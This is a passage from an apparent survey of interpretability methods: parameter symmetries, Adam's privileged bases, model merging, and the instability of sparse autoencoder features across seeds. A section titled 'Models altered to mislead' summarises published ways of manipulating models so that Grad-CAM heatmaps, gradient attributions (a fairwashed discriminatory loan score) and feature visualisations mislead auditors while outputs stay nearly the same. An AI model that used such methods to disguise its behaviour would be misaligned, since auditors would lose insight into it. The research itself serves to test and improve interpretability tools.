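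A head's queries and keys also allow any invertible matrix M in place of the number c, and neither remedy handles this in general. For a loss that depends on two matrices B and A only through their product BA, Kim derives a score that does. Let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. The score is the size of

Π_B·Z + Z·Π_A − Π_B·Z·Π_A,

where Π_B projects onto the column space of B and Π_A onto the row space of A. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, for any invertible G, leaves the product and both spaces unchanged, so the score can't change either. It measures how steeply the loss can change as the product moves among matrices of the same rank. One can compute it from the ordinary gradients of B and A.

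| Score for an attention head | Rescaling by c | Any invertible M |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient size | changes | changes |
| Matrix size times gradient size | same | can change |
| Gradient size after balancing | same | can change |
| Gradient size for the product | same | same |
| Effect of removing the head | same | same |

Removing only part of a product is less safe, because the effect depends on how the product is factored. LoRA, a method for adapting a large model by training few parameters, adds a product BA of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix, and some tools delete individual columns of B along with the matching rows of A. Suppose BA is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. If both factors are the identity, deleting the first column of B and the first row of A removes a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1. With other factors of the same product, the same deletion can remove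 a matrix with first row (1, 100) and second row (0, 0). Kim proves that, across factorizations of the same product, the size of the removed matrix has a positive minimum and no maximum.

A score that stays the same when a model is rewritten isn't necessarily useful. After balancing, the score selected the same heads in both versions of ELECTRA, but removing those heads could still harm performance.

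### Heatmaps that move

Whether input gradients stay the same depends on which output the rewrite preserves. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) used this to manipulate Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the image regions that raise a class's score. They modified the image classifier VGG19 by adding the same term to every logit, equal to ten times the total activation at the top-left position of its last pooling layer. In their examples, the heatmaps moved to the top-left corner, whether the object was a football or a dog. Heatmaps computed from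 the probabilities stayed the same. Further training wouldn't remove the extra term, because the loss doesn't depend on it. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) proposes a heatmap based on the model's full decision instead of a single logit.

This makes it surprising that logit gradients usually highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training also makes the logits reflect how likely an image is within each class, although classification doesn't require it. The gradients became more informative when they strengthened this relationship and less informative when they weakened it.

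Some methods also depend on how the input is represented. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it. This leaves the outputs and input gradients unchanged, but it changes scores that multiply each pixel by its gradient. For example, adding 1 to every pixel raises the score of a pixel with value 0.2 and gradient 3 from 0.6 to 3.6.

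### Models altered to mislead

Other researchers have altered models so that explanations mislead while behaviour stays nearly the same. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading heatmaps. This changed the heatmaps across the whole validation set without harming accuracy.

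Anders, Pasliev and colleagues explain why this is possible in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than the input has dimensions. Training constrains the function only along those directions, so the gradient in the others can be almost anything.

Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes, which are always 0.4 × income, as an input and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look irrelevant. They propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. This gives 0.9 for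 gender, about 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, for both the original and the modified score.

The bank's change alters the function, unlike an exact rewrite, which no test of outputs can detect. An applicant with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.41 would score 10 points lower than before, so anyone who can test such unrealistic inputs can detect the change.

The same distinction applies to feature visualisation, which searches for an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, usually starting from random noise. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change which image activates it most, so researchers have produced misleading visualisations by changing how neurons respond to artificial images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small classifier to a network to distinguish photographs from artificial images. A neuron could then respond to feathers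 in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they added units that activate for visualisations but not for photographs, which made all 512 visualisations in one layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) achieved a similar result without adding parts. They trained a neuron so that, on the artificial images between random noise and a chosen picture, its gradient points towards the picture, and the search moves there step by step. A second term in the loss keeps activations on ordinary images close to their original values. The method in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) also changes which real images activate neurons most, and it lowers accuracy by less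 than 1%. Bareeva and colleagues object that this method doesn't try to preserve internal activations, so it may have changed how the network works as well as how it appears.

Feature visualisation has a related weakness in unaltered networks. Geirhos and colleagues prove that a unit's minimum and maximum activations, and the inputs that produce them, don't in general determine its response to other inputs. In the worst case, no prediction method beats always guessing the midpoint between the unit's minimum and maximum. They also compared activations in Inception-V1, an ordinary image classifier. Through the first two thirds of its layers, activations for a class's photographs differed from activations for its visualisation about as much as they differed from activations for photographs of other classes.

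## Training networks again from new random seeds

A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random starting weights and, usually, the random order of its data. Exact rewrites show how far internal quantities can vary while the function stays the same, but training may produce only some of the possible networks. Researchers find out which by training again from new seeds.

If a property appears in every run, the data, the architecture or the training procedure favours it. But a network that training would never produce might compute exactly the same function without it. Internal differences between runs are also ambiguous, because two runs never learn exactly the same function, and some of these differences may come from differences in their outputs.

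### What the architecture singles out

The architecture makes individual MLP neurons special, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function to a single number. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive 1 and −1, so they output 1 and 0. If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees before the ReLU, they become about 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. A rotation that mixes neurons therefore changes the function, whereas reordering and rescaling them does not.

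By contrast, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged, so neither the 17th entry nor any other axis has a special role in that function.

### Special axes in the residual stream

In trained transformers, individual coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from random directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and tentatively attributed the difference to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. According to a later forum post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, they had shown the effect in a model with 200 million parameters but had not established its cause.

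Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones.

This makes Adam depend on the choice of axes. Suppose there are two weights and the first gradient is (1, 0.1). Gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second, but Adam's first step moves equally far along both, in the direction (1, 1). If we describe the same problem in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.64, 0.78). Adam again steps in the direction (1, 1), which is the direction (1, 0) in the original coordinates. The rotation changes the direction of Adam's step, while gradient descent takes the same step as before. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs wouldn't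 change Adam's step, because Adam applies the same rule to every axis and ignores signs when it measures the size of a gradient.

Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, prove that gradient descent follows the same path under any rotation of the axes, but Adam does so only when the axes are reordered. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, measured how much the choice of axes affects Adam in practice. They rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam and rotated its steps back afterwards, which changes the axes Adam uses without changing the network. Random rotations of all the weights slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16% and that of a small vision transformer by 96%, but made little difference to a ResNet, an older kind of image network. A rotation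 computed from the gradients made GPT-2 train faster than usual, so the standard axes help Adam but are not the best ones.

These experiments concern training speed and don't show that Adam creates the special axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tests the cause more directly, using a version of Adam that computes its running averages in rotated coordinates that don't line up with the model's own axes. This almost eliminated the outlier activations, the unusually large values that a few coordinates take. *S2D* (2026) summarises other evidence. The excess kurtosis of the activations, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values are extreme, rose above 100 in models trained with Adam and stayed much lower with gradient descent. In another study, rotating the axes removed the outliers without hurting performance.

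So special axes recur because of how these models are trained, but the same function can be computed without them. An exact rewrite can remove them after training, as Shashank's rotation did when it spread out the oversized entries in t5-small. Circuits and learned feature dictionaries that recur across seeds may also result from training without being necessary to the function.

### Starting from a rotated copy

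Some rotations of a network's starting weights are symmetries, so they leave its function unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied whether training from the original and rotated weights leads to the same result. In one task, a model has to find a 40 × 40 matrix from fewer than 500 measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's 1,600 entries. The model represents the matrix as a product UVᵀ, which stays the same when U and V are rotated together, just as a head's attention scores stay the same when its queries and keys are rotated together. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, so the one the model finds depends on how it is trained.

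The table shows how much that matrix changed, relative to its size, after different changes to the starting weights.

| Change to the starting weights | Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and sign flips | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Rotation | 0.332 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Tiny random noise | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The value of 0.332 is an average over 12 versions of the task with four rotations each. Reordering and rotation moved the starting weights by almost the same distance, so distance doesn't explain the difference. All the runs fitted the measurements closely, so Adam's solutions differed in the part of the matrix that the measurements don't determine. No set of axes was better on average.

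Singh found the same dependence in attention heads. Two copies of a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 47 from the same data in the same order. Before training, Singh rotated each head's queries and keys in one copy, which left its function unchanged. With gradient descent, the copies continued to agree up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. The copies stayed together under a version of Adam that uses one scale for all the weights, which suggests that Adam's separate scale for each weight caused the divergence.

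Same-function rewrites of a head all have the same query-key product, so these copies are no longer rewrites of each other. The difference in their coordinates, which at first had no effect on the function, led the heads to compute different things.

The results on Adam give some reason to look at the coordinate axes of the residual stream rather than at random directions, but they don't identify which axis to look at. Initial weights are usually drawn in the same way for every coordinate, and Adam's updates don't depend on how the coordinates are ordered. So if entry 17 of the residual stream has huge values in one run, any other entry is just as likely to have them in the next. A finding about entry 17 therefore applies only to that trained model, even if every model has some entry like it.

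### Which neuron does which job

Neurons in an MLP layer have the same numbering problem. In an ordinary network, the random starting weights determine which neuron ends up with which role. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) call neurons identifiable if the same neuron has the same role in every run. This definition concerns what training produces, not whether the network's outputs determine an internal quantity.

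To test whether neurons are identifiable, researchers take two networks trained from different random seeds, run them on the same data, and calculate the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They then find the one-to-one matching of neurons with the highest total correlation. If neurons are identifiable, matching neuron 1 with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2 and so on should score almost as well.

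Bürgin and colleagues tested architectures that remove exact reordering symmetry by freezing some of each neuron's incoming weights, in a pattern that differs between neurons but is the same in every run. When the frozen weights had large random values, pairing neurons by their original positions was nearly the best way to match them across networks on two image datasets. When the frozen weights were all zero, the exact symmetry was still absent, but separately trained networks could not be averaged successfully without matching their neurons first.

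This is because two neurons with different wiring can compute the same functions on the inputs that occur in the data. In an example from the paper, a layer's four inputs are always (a, εa, b, εb), where a and b are independent signals and ε is a fixed number. Neuron 1 is connected only to the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only to the second and third.

If ε is 1, both neurons have full access to both signals and can swap roles without larger weights. If ε is 0.1, neuron 1 can read a with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 10 to read b at the same strength, and the reverse is true for neuron 2. Swapping roles is still possible, but it raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to 200, and training tends to avoid large weights. A swap is impossible only when ε is zero.

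Real data resemble the case where ε is large. Neighbouring pixels, for example, carry much of the same information, so removing a few connections hardly restricts what a neuron can do. Large frozen weights work better because they give each neuron a strong initial response of its own, which is hard to cancel.

The effect of large frozen weights depends on the data. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 neurons and large frozen weights on artificial data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 directions, then averaged the weights of two runs without matching neurons. The averaged network was less accurate than the originals by 46.4 percentage points with 2 directions, 15.7 with 8, and 6.1 with 32. When the data vary in only a few directions, many of the 64 neurons have similar frozen responses, so they can again swap roles with little effect on the network's output.

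Freezing weights makes neurons identifiable but also limits what a layer can learn. In ordinary networks, a claim that neuron 12 detects feathers won't carry over to a new run, though some neuron in that run might detect them. Testing whether one does requires first matching neurons between the runs.

### Merging separately trained transformers

If two networks differed only by symmetries, we could undo the symmetries and get identical weights. Separately trained networks never match that closely, so researchers use a weaker test. They use exact symmetries to align the two networks, average the weights, and check whether the averaged network still works.

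Neurons need to be aligned before two networks' weights are averaged, even if the networks compute the same function. For example, the two-neuron network 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x) computes the same function when its neurons are swapped. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions gives two neurons, each with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. For positive x, the averaged network outputs 2x instead of 6x, and for negative x it outputs 0 instead of −x.

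Researchers usually test mixtures in many proportions and report the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above that of the original networks for the worst mixture. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained small six-layer vision transformers from different seeds. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without alignment. They then searched for the rotation of the residual stream and the reorderings of heads and neurons that gave the mixtures the lowest loss, and the barrier fell to zero. For two small six-layer GPT-2-style models, it fell from 4.35 to 0.41.

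With only reorderings of the residual stream's axes allowed, and no rotation, the barriers were 0.45 and 1.58. All of these models were trained with Adam. If Adam gave each axis a distinct role, as neurons have, we might expect reordering to be enough to align the models. The result suggests that Adam does this only partially, although the test may have failed partly because it did not include sign flips.

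In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the method to much larger models. They also adjusted the invertible matrices inside each attention head and transformed both networks instead of one.

| Pair of models | Difference in training data | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | duplicates kept or removed | 9.89 | 0.86 |
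| Pythia, 160 million | duplicates kept or removed | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | duplicates kept or removed | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | duplicates kept or removed | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | educational web pages or a mixed collection | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | two released versions | 8.10 | 1.53 |

For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 13 for the original models and at most 15.7 for the mixtures. Without alignment, the mixtures' perplexity reached 558. The pairs in the table mostly differ in their training data, so they don't isolate the effect of a new seed. The low barriers are more impressive given this difference, but it is also harder to explain why OLMo did so much worse than Pythia.

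The barriers probably overstate how similar the networks are. Li and Shen searched for the alignments using text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on other text from the same collection. An alignment can't change what either original model computes, but it does change what a mixture computes, so the search can adapt the mixtures to WikiText. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the search can adjust about 25 million numbers in the residual rotation and the value-output matrices alone. One mixture had a perplexity of 9.7, better than either original, which looks like the result of this adaptation.

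The mixtures also did much worse on other tasks. On a test of science questions, the original 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 83.9%, while the average of the two models scored 64.4% with alignment and 35.5% without it. On a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50%, the corresponding scores were 71.0%, 56.4% and 54.4%. Li and Shen suggest that a longer search might preserve more of these abilities.

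Even a barrier of zero doesn't show that two networks work the same way internally. Singh trained a small language model for 300 steps, made a copy with rotated queries and keys, and continued training both with Adam. After alignment, averaging the two networks did not raise the loss, but their query-key products still differed by 28%.

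## Training sparse autoencoders again from new random seeds

Researchers can keep a network fixed and retrain only the tool they use to interpret it. If the retrained tool produces a different result, the ambiguity must lie in how to describe the network, because its weights and activations haven't changed.

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more than any other tool in this way. An SAE is a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many researchers hoped these directions would be the features the model itself uses.

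### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents each feature as a direction in its activations but has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference when only a few features are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions from recorded activations.

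For an activation vector h, the SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The entries of z are called latents. They are never negative, and most of them are zero on any given input. Each latent has a direction, which is its column of W_dec, and the output ĥ adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their activations. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty),

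so the SAE has to reproduce h using few latents. In a ReLU SAE, σ is ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the latents' activations, known as the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE usually has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers (or a language model) look at the texts that activate it and write a description.

An SAE has the usual symmetries of a network with one hidden layer, but they cause few problems. Standard training fixes the length of every direction at 1, so the latents can't be rescaled, and researchers can undo reordering by matching the latents of two SAEs.

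The size of the dictionary is a bigger problem. A typical SAE for GPT-2 small has 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so there are at least 15,616 independent ways to change the latents without changing ĥ. Sparsity is supposed to select one set of latents from those that give the same ĥ, but more than one can be equally sparse.

Suppose a model represents wind as a point in a plane. One SAE has latents for north, east, south and west, and another has latents for north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. For a wind with components 4 east and 3 north, the first SAE gives 4 × east + 3 × north, and the second gives about 4.95 × north-east + 0.71 × south-east. Both SAEs reconstruct the wind exactly, apart from rounding, using two latents. A TopK SAE with k = 2 would have no reconstruction error with either dictionary, or with any other rotation of the four directions. The activations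 therefore determine the plane but not which pair of directions should describe a given wind.

An L1 penalty sometimes breaks the tie. The penalty for a wind of strength 1 blowing from south to north is 1 with the first dictionary and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with the second. The first dictionary therefore has the lower average penalty if most winds blow along the four main compass directions. If winds are equally common in all directions, the average penalties are equal and the tie remains.

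### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, 42% were.

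Training a few more SAEs doesn't find all the missing latents. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of which texts would activate it. The latent matched with it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else.

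Overlap between seeds rose with longer training but fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or a larger k. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, found that over 90% of latents were shared.

However, the more stable SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. In the table, a latent counts as recurring in another run if that run has a latent whose decoder similarity to it is at least 0.7.

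| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

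The wind example suggests why. With k = 2, a TopK SAE has the same loss for dictionaries that would have different L1 penalties. With k = 1, its loss, like the L1 penalty, would be lower for a dictionary of the main compass directions if most winds blew along them. This fits the finding that a smaller k makes latents more stable.

### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with k = 64, each on the same billion tokens in the same order. They then estimated every latent's reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 SAEs in which it recurred. The mean rate was about 75%. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

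The unstable latents mostly seemed to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro" or containing "wr". Stable latents more often had descriptions like "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions". Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy.

To test how much each group matters, they removed latents from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. A stable latent is active on 0.44% of tokens on average and an unstable one on 0.18%, so they removed four times as many latents in the unstable test as in the stable one, which more than compensates for the difference in frequency. Removing stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

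An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something real, like the north-east latent. The evidence favours the second explanation for at least some unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as that other SAE's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE also worked about as well on another.

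The region they share is large, though. The unstable latents effectively span 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable ones. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the variance of any set of vectors, so some agreement between seeds is unavoidable.

They also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain such a low rate, because among 20 directions spread around a plane, nearly every direction has a neighbour with a similarity well above 0.7. So many of the latents must have pointed partly out of the plane or crowded together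 within it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

More training doesn't solve the problem either. The unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Why the percentages disagree

The mean reappearance rate of 75% is hard to compare with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, because the SAEs came from different models and had different sizes, and Paulo and Belrose required encoder weights to match as well as decoder directions. The reported figure also depends on how the results are summarized. For the same 96 SAEs, one could report that 75% of latents recur in a typical other run, that about half recur in nearly all runs, or that about a tenth recur in almost none.

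Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs from three seeds on images of handwritten digits and counted the shared latents under two rules. About 48% of latents had a decoder direction with a similarity above 0.7 to one in another SAE, but only 1.7% were shared under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. One-to-one matching probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found that it made little difference compared with taking the nearest latent, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

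The share of unstable latents also varies between models and layers. With 16,384 latents, it was 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B and 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2. With 65,536 latents, it was 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

The threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so north just passes as a match for north-east, and the two wind dictionaries would count as the same. Three directions 120 degrees apart can also describe every wind with two active latents, but if we rotate them by 60 degrees, the nearest directions have a similarity of 0.5 and nothing matches. The ambiguity is the same in both cases, but this threshold reveals it only in the second.

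A latent can closely match a feature's direction without responding to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model whose features were known. In a well-trained SAE, the matching latent never activated when the feature was present for 2 of the 22 closely matched features. In a poor one, this happened for 17 features. One cause is that two features can point in opposite directions. If the matching rule ignores signs, a latent for one also matches the other, even though it stays at zero when the other is present.

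### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers choose the number of latents before training, and this choice also affects which features they find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the latents form a complete list of features that cannot be divided further.

To test completeness, they inserted single latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a latent duplicates something the smaller SAE already represents, the reconstruction gets worse because that part is counted twice. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds something that was missing. On layer 8 of GPT-2, many latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents improved the reconstruction of an SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smaller SAE resembled it. Such latents kept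 appearing as the SAEs grew to 12,288 latents.

Other latents in the larger SAEs seemed to combine smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square as "blue" plus "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one latent. Training for sparsity favours the nine combinations even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

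A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first, to look for combinations among them. In GPT-2, a meta-SAE trained on 49,152 decoder directions described each one as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model correctly picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE.

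This evidence is weaker against atomic features than against completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein direction may not come from these parts. Even when a direction can be written as a sum of parts, the model may still use it as a single unit, as it could with "blue square".

### When features are provably recoverable

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that activations can determine their features under certain conditions. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of feature directions with positive coefficients. If there are n features, the main conditions are:

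- Each vector contains only a few features, a number that doesn't grow with n.
- A feature that is present has a sizeable coefficient on average.
- Any two features rarely occur together. The share of one feature's appearances in which the other is also present must be much smaller than 1/√n.
- All feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose two sets of features both meet these conditions and produce the same activations. The theorem implies that they are nearly the same apart from their order and length, though one set may split a feature into several narrower ones. But it doesn't rule out another set that produces the same activations without meeting the conditions.

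The coloured shapes are an example of this. If the features are separate colours and shapes, a third of all blue objects are square, which is not much smaller than 1/√6, or about 0.41. If the features are the nine combinations, no two occur together, but "blue square" and "blue circle" share blue, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Neither description meets all the conditions, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

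Real activations probably don't meet the conditions either. For 16,384 features, 1/√n is about 0.8%, so a feature that is present at 1% of tokens breaks the condition even if it is independent of all the others, because it accompanies every other feature 1% of the time. Related concepts occur together far more often. For example, nearly every text about rugby is also about sport. Some concepts may not have separate directions. Leask and colleagues cite a study in which a group of GPT-2 latents represented the days of the week in a circle.

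Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training method finds all the features, but the proof requires further assumptions, such as random feature directions and a very wide SAE. They estimate the required width at about a million latents per feature when three features are present at a time and each latent is active on 1% of inputs. In their simulations, where the latents could influence one another during training, fewer than ten latents per feature were enough.

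Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, are more pessimistic, partly because they want the latents to match the true feature values as well as the directions. In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. Those two partly cancel, leaving 0.2, so an SAE with the correct directions gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No other method could recover the true values from this activation alone, because 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. Cui and colleagues guarantee full recovery only when features are so rare that two are almost never present at once.

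Theorems of this kind apply to a real model only if its activations meet the assumptions or the result still holds when they are slightly violated. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a latent with a recognisable meaning is not evidence that either condition is met.

### Comparisons with random directions

Even when the data determine the features, training may not find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

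When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. TopK recovered the most here despite being one of the least stable types on GPT-2, so stability across seeds isn't a reliable measure of correctness either.

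The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder weights. In a third, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The third version did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and its latents' descriptions predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90%. However, a similarity of 0.8 lets training determine 36% of a direction's squared length, so these directions are far from purely random. When the directions were fully frozen, the explained variance fell to 58%.

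The frozen SAEs cast the most doubt on sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can predict a concept such as the sentiment of a text. An SAE with frozen random directions scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features.

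Stability across seeds is a more demanding test than whether a latent gets a convincing description. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Many latents still got convincing descriptions, but hardly any were stable across seeds.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Starting SAEs from the same seed is the easiest way to make them agree. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Agreement between those SAEs may therefore partly reflect their shared starting weights.

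Jedryszek and Crook instead added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, this raised the share of latents that met the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%. These percentages count only latents still alive after training, and the penalty killed most latents. With k = 40, about 1,700 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with fewer latents to begin with would find much the same features, but they did not test this.

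Chen and colleagues adjusted each latent's bias so that the latent would be active with a chosen frequency. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, their SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, but SAEs trained with an ordinary L1 penalty were even more consistent in three of four comparisons.

Pooling runs avoids much of the loss in accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the directions from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, an SAE built from these directions reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on descriptions and sparse probing, and slightly lower on two tests of removing concepts. Some of its directions became less reproducible during the extra training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction.

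All these methods add a preference that doesn't come from the activations, much as minimising squared weights selected √6 in the two-neuron network. A stable dictionary makes results easier to reproduce, but its features are only as well justified as the added preference.

### The model's own features or a useful description

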